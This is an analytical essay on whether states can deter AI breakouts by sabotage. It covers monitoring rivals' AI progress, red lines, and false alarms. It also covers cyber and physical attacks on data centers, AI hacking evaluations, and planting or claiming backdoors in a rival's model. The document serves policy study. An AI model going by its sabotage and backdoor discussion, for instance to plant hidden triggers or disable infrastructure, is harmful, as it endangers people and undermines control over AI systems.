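Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could choose earlier red lines with wider safety margins, supported by inspections. This would lengthen *a*. It is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, but it makes MAIM less attractive, since states would have to agree on more limits and let inspectors check them.

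Forecasts of a recursion's speed differ widely. In July 2025, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the automation of AI research. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes one camp that expects automated research to bring rapid acceleration and another that sees AI tools as a mundane extension of existing software. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in some economic models, automation squeezes many years of progress into months.

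METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a fairly slow forecast. It uses 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. Most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. That increase would be spread over a couple of years, so a slower state might have time to respond.

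The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Evidence from 2026 has since counted against that lower estimate of the speedup.

### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

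The main measurement is a single score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on METR's choices, and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

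METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

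A doubling in the rate of progress would be enough to defeat the slower state in the worked example. If the six-month breakout time was estimated from the old rate of progress, an attack in month 4 comes in time only if progress has sped up by a factor of less than 1.5. At a factor of 1.4, the breakout takes 4.3 months and the attack arrives with just over a week to spare, but at 1.9 it takes 3.2 months and the attack is too late. METR's uncertainty covers both outcomes, though these figures are rough because benchmark scores are a crude guide to how long a breakout would take.

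Acceleration could make the other condition easier to meet. If the slower state's AI sped up its research just as much, both breakout times in the example would halve, to 3 months and 9, and the slower state would need to delay its rival by 2 months instead of 8. This overstates the gain, because a six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. If the tolerable lead halved as well, the slower state would need a delay of 5 months. In either case, an attack in month 4 would come too late, because the faster state would already have broken out in month 3.

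By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. Google was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

Google's finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, because Google and Anthropic may have automated their research to different degrees. METR and Google also measured different things. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Google's finding concerns the whole research process, where faster coding helps less if people still have to choose and check the experiments.

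Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, recounts a late-November interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their rapid release. Google had released four in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people, and he may have meant something modest. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, uses the same term for a broad spectrum, from AI-written code for filtering data to an AI that builds its successor with no human involved.

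Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data has AI leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolate from a short run of data from a single company, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. They also forecast when recursive self-improvement might start, which is little help in estimating how long it would then take.

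The fastest project matters more to the slower state than the average one, since a government planning a breakout would presumably use its best laboratory. Google's finding should therefore do little to reassure it if METR is right about Anthropic. The slower state would also have to plan without knowing which breakout time it faced. If it thought three months and six months were equally likely, its chance of causing enough delay in the worked example would fall from 64 percent to 32 percent, because the attack would achieve nothing in half the cases.

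## What the slower state can see

In the worked example, the slower state recognizes a breakout after two months. A real government's speed would depend on what evidence gets out of its rival's data centers, and on how much of that evidence would look the same if the rival were keeping its promises. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM relies on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its authors acknowledge.

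### Chips, buildings and power

A rival's chip supply limits what it could do, so its chip purchases are worth counting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses mostly public sources to estimate a data center's chip count from its power capacity and from data on which companies own which chips. For instance, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. An intelligence agency with informants among the suppliers could presumably make more accurate estimates.

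A chip count reveals very little about what the chips are doing. The same hardware can run a public chatbot, train a new model or run thousands of copies of an AI researcher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which sellers must identify their buyers, to learn how China uses its computing power.

Construction is the easiest thing to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a developer's announcements with satellite images. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that Khazna had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was probably not near completion until August. Images taken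 before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold.

Outsiders still miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46 percent of it on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Small data centers could make up a significant share of the rest. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A state that planned to cheat might choose buildings like these.

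Analysts estimate a site's power capacity mainly by counting its cooling equipment. For Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, against a published figure of 300. The estimates describe how much power a site could use, because satellite images show cooling towers but not how fast their fans are turning. Thermal imaging could help show how much it is using. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can detect heat sources as small as 3.5 meters across. It might reveal that a supposedly idle data center was running, but a recursion would probably look much like heavy chatbot traffic.

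### People, messages and released models

Arnold notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to watch the professional activities of AI developers' scientists. If leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, a rival would have good reason to suspect a secret project but would learn much less about its progress. Staff movements also become less informative once a recursion begins, because AI then does the research without the scientists.

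Stolen communications are the best evidence of what a rival intends, since they might include its plans and its internal test results. The slower state may have an advantage in stealing them if the United States is the faster one. Arnold, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thought American labs had lax security in 2025, and added that Chinese labs were probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance. But a government planning a breakout would presumably tighten security first.

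MIRI's David Abecassis notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. Even a spy who read every email would therefore find only guesses about the model's abilities, and foreign analysts would have to guess how seriously to take them.

Released models are the easiest evidence to check, especially when developers publish the weights, as many Chinese firms do. But a released model shows only what its developer could do when it finished the model, perhaps months earlier. A state also has no reason to publish its best work during a breakout. A sudden stop in releases might be a warning, though a developer could also stop because of a safety problem or a change in business strategy.

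### Why a recursion is harder to see than a building site

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the whole breakout in the worked example takes six months. If the faster state needed a new data center for its breakout, it would spend many months building it in plain view of satellites.

A developer could instead start a recursion with chips that are already installed, by taking them away from customers or other research and using them to run AI researchers. The data center's roof and substation would look the same, and its power use might hardly change. The Federation's report finds ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than for tracking what happens afterward, because little changes on the outside of a finished data center. Parked cars show that staff are probably there, but not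 much else. Customers might notice the change before it showed up in satellite images, if their service became slower or more expensive.

The slower state could thus get plenty of warning, partly from satellites, that its rival was acquiring the means to break out. But it might get very little warning that the breakout had begun, because only espionage, defectors or inspectors are likely to reveal that. Two months is therefore an optimistic detection time for a state without good sources inside the project.

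### Arnold's critique

Arnold sees four obstacles to observation. One is that MAIM relies on the wrong measures, or at least too few. It concentrates on computing power, chips and data centers, but AI can also advance through new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

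The surprise did the United States little harm, since DeepSeek was catching up and did not hide its model once it was ready. But a state that counts its faster rival's chips could make the same mistake. If the rival found an algorithm that needed half as much computation, its breakout time would shrink without any change that a satellite could detect. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that the problem will grow, because better algorithms and training spread across many sites should eventually allow progress beyond today's frontier without big data centers.

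Like Abecassis, Arnold worries that progress could be too fast for outsiders to recognize and respond to, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. Even if progress were slower, each government would know that a sudden breakthrough was possible and might assume the worst from ambiguous evidence. It could wait for better information or attack at once. If each side expected the other to attack on suspicion, each would have a reason to strike first.

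AI development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification will help once development needs fewer resources, but Arnold objects that the tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late. For now, dispersal is probably the least serious of the four obstacles, because a recursion that threatened other countries would probably need one of the largest collections of chips, and there are few of those to watch.

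The last obstacle is that espionage can raise tensions. A spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also find out how to build it, and the victim can't be sure which the spy was after. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some spying during the Cold War, but a few botched missions still almost led to dangerous escalation. Suspicion would be especially strong when breakout times are unequal, because the slower state has more to gain from stealing its rival's methods.

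States would also have reason to lie about their progress. Arnold imagines China spreading false information to seem further behind than it is, to protect its projects from sabotage. If the United States discovered the deception, it might disbelieve reassuring evidence that was true.

### Where to draw the red line

A government with excellent spies still has to decide what to look for. Abecassis sets three requirements for a red line: the rival can't reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, outsiders can monitor it, and the state making the threat can explain it clearly. Besides intelligence recursion, *Superintelligence Strategy* names highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. Abecassis doubts that lines based on such capabilities can meet these requirements.

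AI capabilities advance broadly. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if the company only wanted to sell a programming tool. A red line that covered this model would stop a lot of ordinary commercial work, which MAIM is supposed to allow, but exempting the model might let the dangerous capability through.

Models can also improve after their initial training. Developers can train a model further or give it "scaffolding" (software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), and they can't fully foresee the results. An inspector might therefore correctly find a model harmless, but that finding could be out of date a few months later. A rival watching for large new training runs could miss the change.

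A state could also cheat in small steps, which Abecassis calls "salami slicing" and which Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh expected of Iran. The help that AI gives to AI researchers increases gradually, so research may not become autonomous on any particular day. A line at, say, a doubling in the speed of progress would be hard to monitor from outside, since even METR's inside assessment of Anthropic produced a wide range of estimates, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

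Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor much more easily than research. The world would then have to wait longer for other benefits of AI. Barnett and Scher similarly think that sabotage threats would be more stable if states combined better monitoring with limits on AI infrastructure, because the limits would lengthen breakout times. Strict enough limits would also help the slower state detect cheating, because a cheater would have to acquire more chips and house them somewhere, and construction is the easiest activity for outsiders to see.

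### Threats that need inspections, and inspections that need threats

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to win inspections by threatening sabotage, which Abecassis finds circular. A state's threat is credible only if it can tell when its rival has crossed the red line. If it can't tell without inspections, it needs them before it can credibly make the threat that is supposed to win them.

Abecassis sees one way out, which is for the slower state to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. It could do this without knowing what its rival was doing. But Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. Anything they disclosed under pressure would also need very careful checking.

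The problem is less circular than Abecassis suggests, because a state can threaten to act on suspicion. It could announce that it will treat any large data center closed to inspectors as a possible recursion. The rival would then have a reason to admit inspectors, even if no outsider knew what the data center was doing. This threat depends on facts the slower state can see, the data center and the refusal to admit inspectors. Its weakness is that the slower state must be willing to attack projects that may be innocent, and the rival must believe it is willing.

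Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is a realistic path to inspections because states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason. They seem right about motives, but their argument doesn't explain how a state that can't yet see its rival's progress would make its first threat credible. The slower state would therefore do better to agree on inspections before its rival is close to breaking out.

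### Whether the replies hold when time is short

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct also restrain people without defining it exactly. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to be useful, including a threat to attack if a rival builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

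The power-grid example supports ambiguity about the response more than ambiguity about the offense. If an attack blacked out half of America, everyone would know it had happened, and the only question would be how to respond. If the faster state started a recursion, the slower state might not know. Ambiguity about the offense could also delay the slower state's response if its leaders began arguing about where the line was only after the evidence arrived. They could avoid this by agreeing on a precise line in secret while staying vague in public, but then the faster state might cross it without realizing.

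Another reply is that early attacks can make a red line clear if talks fail to do so. Suppose the slower state in the worked example uses its first attack, in month 4, as a mild warning that does no real damage. If it waits a month for an answer and has a severe attack ready, it can still strike in month 5, but if it waits two months, the breakout is already complete. To gain time, it could send the warning in month 1, when it has suspicions but no firm evidence. Mild attacks suit this better than severe ones because they would do less harm if the project turned out to be innocent. The reply therefore holds best for a state that is prepared to be wrong quite often and whose rival will recognize a warning.

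In their broadest reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs could push states into premature attacks, but they say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM's measures would reduce it. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't help a slower state choose between sabotage threats and more equal breakout times.

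A state that relies on sabotage needs better intelligence than one that can catch up, because poor visibility does much more harm when breakout times are unequal. Suppose the slower state in the worked example notices nothing until its rival finishes in month 6, and only then starts its own breakout. It finishes in month 24, 18 months after its rival. If both states could break out in 6 months, it would finish in month 12, and the rival's 6-month lead would be just short enough to tolerate.

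### Missed breakouts and false alarms

The slower state can miss a real breakout, for example if its spies fail to learn about a powerful new model architecture. It can also mistake other activity for a breakout. In Arnold's hypothetical example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They start sabotaging Chinese projects, and China retaliates.

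Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that the faster state is breaking out. The slower state's analysts are quick to raise the alarm. They flag 90 percent of real breakouts, but also 10 percent of the cases in which nothing is wrong. When they do raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

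so about two alarms in three are false. If the analysts demanded stronger evidence, they might flag only 1 percent of innocent cases. About three-quarters of alarms would then be real if they still caught 60 percent of breakouts, but they would miss the other 40 percent.

A frightened government might act on the weaker evidence. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping a real breakout and *C* the cost of attacking an innocent project. If an attack would certainly work, it is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of a real breakout is higher than

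*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If leaders think *B* is ten times *C*, they should attack at any probability above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. They would therefore attack on every alarm the quick analysts raised, even though most were false. This result depends on the estimate of *C*, which would be far higher if the attack led to war. But it shows why Arnold expects fear of missing a breakout to cause false alarms, since a government that thinks defeat would be permanent will accept many mistakes to avoid it.

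A similar false alarm nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept it.

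*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

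It is hard to know how close the two countries came to fighting, since a boarding might not have led to war. But the slower state's analysts would have similar reasons to use AI. They might have only weeks to search a huge number of intercepted messages for signs of a recursion. AI could help them detect one sooner, but its mistakes could also reach leaders sooner and look trustworthy.

A false report about a recursion would probably be harder to correct than one about a ship, because the slower state can't inspect its rival's data center the way sailors can open a container. It could still recheck its intelligence, as the American officials did, but it has little time. In the worked example, one extra month of checking lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds from 64 to 51 percent, and after two extra months the attack would land just as the breakout was complete.

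## What cyber sabotage can do to an AI project

In the worked example, every successful attack delays the rival by four months. Delays from real cyberattacks would vary much more. An attack that spoiled a training run would probably set the rival back days or weeks, while one that damaged data center equipment or left the rival unsure whether it could trust its finished model might set it back months.

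### Spoiled training runs

If an attacker tampers with a training run, the developer loses the work done since the tampering began, plus the time it takes to find and fix the cause. The developer can then go back to a saved copy of the model from before the attack.

Developers already save copies of a model regularly during training, because hardware often breaks down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, but more than 90 percent of the time went to useful training. Sabotage is harder to notice than a broken chip, but MIRI's David Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance meticulously during pretraining, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run was complete.

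Suppose an attacker starts corrupting a 90-day training run on day 30. If the developer notices on day 40 and needs five days to fix the problem, it can resume on day 45 from the copy of the model saved on day 30, and loses 15 days. If it notices only when the run ends, it loses 65 days. But damage large enough to matter would tend to show up in the developer's measurements before then, and damage small enough to escape them might leave the model only slightly worse.

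Even a 65-day loss would probably delay the whole project only slightly, since the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days.

Destroying every saved copy of the rival's best models would do far more harm, since the rival would have to train them again. But the rival can keep copies on drives with no network connection, and one surviving copy of each model is enough to avoid retraining.

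### Damaged equipment

The main precedent for destroying machinery by hacking is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It was designed to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without a military strike, by making centrifuges at the Natanz plant break down in ways that Iranian engineers would blame on bad parts or their own mistakes.

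Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have, or roughly 1,000 out of 9,000, according to Abecassis. Outside analysts inferred the number affected from how many centrifuges Iran replaced, some of which may have failed for other reasons.

Experts disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. In 2012, David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical because Iran's enrichment had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks and that the evidence for a serious setback was weak. Barzashka thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran in the long run by making it more careful about security. Any estimate of the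 delay depends on how fast Iran would have enriched uranium without the attacks, which nobody can observe.

An attack with Stuxnet's coverage would barely slow an AI breakout. Suppose it destroyed 11 percent of the rival's chips and the project slowed by the same proportion. In month 4 of the worked example, with two months of work left, the delay would be

2 × (1/0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.25 months

or about a week. Even on the first day of the breakout it would be only about three weeks. To cost the rival four months, an attack in month 4 would have to put two-thirds of its chips out of action for six months.

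Stuxnet is also a discouraging precedent because it was slow. The attackers spent years preparing it and many months doing the damage, whereas the slower state in the example has four months between detecting the breakout and its completion.

Abecassis thinks it would be difficult to sabotage a large share of a project's AI chips. The project may use several types of hardware run by different organizations, and an operator who noticed the attack could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. But the shutdown could itself delay the project, because an operator who wasn't sure the intruders had gone might keep a data center off while looking for them. The attacker would then gain time, perhaps days or weeks, without destroying much.

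Repair time would depend mostly on which spare parts the owner had in stock. Replacing a few broken parts might take days or weeks. A delay of months is plausible if the attack ruined a large share of the chips, or electrical equipment that had to be made to order. But the owner might not have to wait for repairs. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the owner could move the work to another site. A government in the middle of a breakout could presumably take over chips that cloud companies were using for something else. The attack would therefore delay the project only until its owner had repaired the data center or found a substitute, whichever came first.

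Destructive cyberattacks have also been rare. *Against racing to AGI* notes that there have been few very damaging ones even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities, and concludes that severe, targeted damage is difficult for them. That record may understate what hackers could do, since a country that is already at war can use missiles instead. Still, it is a reason to think that four months per successful attack is optimistic for cyberattacks alone. If each success cost the rival only one month, the slower state would need eight of them, and the chance that eight attempts all worked would be

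0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

This assumes that it could fit them all in before the rival finished.

### Delay or denial

The critics mainly object that cyber sabotage would delay an AI project without preventing it from succeeding. Abecassis points to the saved copies and the difficulty of hitting enough hardware, while Wildeford and Delaney emphasize that the victim can rebuild and relocate. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotaging a data center doesn't undo improvements in algorithms and chip design. Progress elsewhere would also continue, so a project that restarted after a long outage might run faster than before.

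The objection is convincing if the aim is to keep a rival from ever building the system. But the slower state in the worked example needs only eight months of delay, so it cares about how long the delays last and whether they add up.

In the tabletop exercises, too, mutual sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Abecassis describes this result as stable, but it could be bad for the slower state. If mutual sabotage halved the speed of both projects from the start, the breakout times in the worked example would rise from 6 and 18 months to 12 and 36. The slower state would have more time to respond, but the gap would double from 12 months to 24. That might not leave it twice as badly off, because a lead of a given length is worth less when the leader's further progress is also slow. But the slower state would gain much more by slowing its rival without being slowed in return.

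Hackers could also help the slower state catch up by stealing the weights of its rival's model. A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that this is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Saved copies don't protect against theft. If the slower state in the example stole the finished system in month 8, its rival would have had sole possession for 2 months instead of 14. The thief might still be at a disadvantage. Delaney notes that China has fewer chips and so might not be competitive even with the same models. Theft would also leave two states with the system that the limit was meant to prevent.

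### Attack and defense in 2026

AI has become much better at hacking since the critics wrote in 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has measured this with simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported.

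AISI then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had built a weak path into earlier networks for the models to find, but it didn't put one in Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

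The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. The British AI minister said the government had not expected a model to solve the test until the following year (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

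Some of the test's conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The missing safeguards matter little here, because a government with its own models could switch them off too. Nobody was defending the network, which is a more important difference from a real attack. Human defenders might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours and thrown it out. AISI still regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, partly because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen in such tests before.

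Even if the models could have beaten human defenders, the test measured only whether they could get into a network, and a saboteur also has to do lasting damage. A company that lost control of its network for a day could restore its systems from backups. Zero Energy was also an office-type network rather than the machinery that powers and cools a data center. The result is strong evidence that intrusion has become cheap, but it doesn't show how many months an intrusion would delay a government's rival.

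The best models still fail against harder targets at least some of the time. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges in the "Hard" category, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite." A project that a government was determined to protect might be closer in difficulty to that category than to an ordinary company, but a state attacker would also have skilled people working alongside the AI.

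A leading AI company has also had a real intrusion. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic said they had not reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

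This intrusion is better evidence about espionage than about sabotage. Similar access could shorten the slower state's detection time, and salary records might help that state find an employee to bribe. But Cathedral's agents did not interrupt Anthropic's work on AI. The case also doesn't prove that Anthropic's most closely guarded systems were safe, because a hostile government would probably have kept trying past the point where a security startup would stop and write its report.

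British officials think that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but none of them exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The organizations in trouble were those that had neglected basic security, which is somewhat reassuring for careful defenders.

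A leading AI project could probably defend itself better than most organizations. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that such a project might use so many AIs to find and fix bugs that even a powerful state would struggle to break in. The faster state would presumably have better AI for this work. Its advantage would also grow during a breakout, unless it spent all its computing power on research.

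### Doubt about the finished model

The attacks considered so far delay the rival's AI. Delaney suggests that China could instead plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. One example is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows. If the United States couldn't rule this out, it might not trust the model in sensitive military uses, and would then find it harder to turn its AI lead into dominance.

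Saved copies are less useful here, because the victim may not know which are clean. The victim could search the model and its training records for tampering, but finding none would not prove the model was clean. It could instead train a replacement using only data and code it trusted. That might take a few months, or longer if it didn't know how far back the tampering went.

In the worked example, such a delay could be enough by itself. Suppose the rival finishes its system in month 6 but keeps it out of military use until month 14 while it looks for backdoors. The slower state finishes in month 20, so only the rival has a militarily usable system for 6 months, the longest the slower state would tolerate. The tampering has to happen before the model is finished, but the slower state could reveal it afterward. The resulting doubt could therefore help a state that had prepared well but noticed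 the breakout too late to stop it.

A bluff would be less effective. The slower state could easily claim to have planted a backdoor when it hadn't, so the rival would have reason to doubt the claim. Proof that the state's hackers had been inside the developer's network would make the claim more believable, but revealing too much would help the rival find and remove the flaw.

The rival could also get a great deal out of an AI that it didn't fully trust. Engineers can test a missile that the AI designed, and programmers can check whether a flaw it found in enemy software is real. Distrust would be a bigger obstacle to letting AI run a missile defense system, where a backdoor might stay hidden until a war. Distrust might not slow an intelligence recursion much, because the developer can test the results of AI research. But a cautious government might worry that a compromised model would pass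 its flaws on to its successors.

It is hard to predict how cautious the rival would be. A government that felt safe could spend eight months looking for a backdoor, but one that expected further attacks, or thought the slower state was about to catch up, might use the model anyway. If the backdoor was real, the slower state would face a powerful military AI that the rival could not fully control.

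## What physical attacks on data centers can do

A bomb can destroy chips, cooling equipment and transformers that a hacker might only manage to switch off. Physical attacks are therefore more likely than cyberattacks to cause the delays of several months that the slower state in the worked example needs. The first physical attacks on data centers were Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026, so the record is short, but attacks on nuclear programs go back further.

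### Why large AI data centers are exposed

Large AI data centers are hard to hide or protect, mainly because they use so much electricity, and their owners can't move them when a crisis begins. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, says a traditional data center might need 20 megawatts or more, but a single AI training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Some planned campuses are far larger, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one on 13,000 acres in Montana.

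Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. A rack of AI chips (a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator) can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. If the cooling fails, the chips have to shut down within minutes, so an attacker can stop them by hitting only the cooling equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Much of this equipment is outdoors or on the roof.

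Data centers usually have backup generators, but these need fuel, and an attacker could hit the generators too. Some planned campuses would have their own power supply. One proposed in rural Utah, for instance, would have a nine-gigawatt power station with a dedicated gas pipeline. An attack on that power station could stop the whole campus at once.

As with cyberattacks, the longest outages would come from ruined chips and from electrical equipment that has to be made to order. In the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two years or more for a large transformer, though a government with an urgent need could take one meant for another buyer. An attacker who wanted a long delay would therefore target the halls that hold the chips, while one who wanted to send a warning might target the power lines, which engineers can repair much sooner.

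### Burial and dispersal

The faster state could try to protect its project by putting it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

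Construction time is a stronger argument against burying data centers than cost is. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, so a great power that badly wanted a buried data center could probably pay for one. But if an ordinary data center takes 18 to 30 months to build, a buried one would take 4.5 to 12.5 years. That is too slow for a state that wants to break out soon, and it gives rivals years to notice the digging. A state that expected the standoff to last a decade might still think building one worthwhile.

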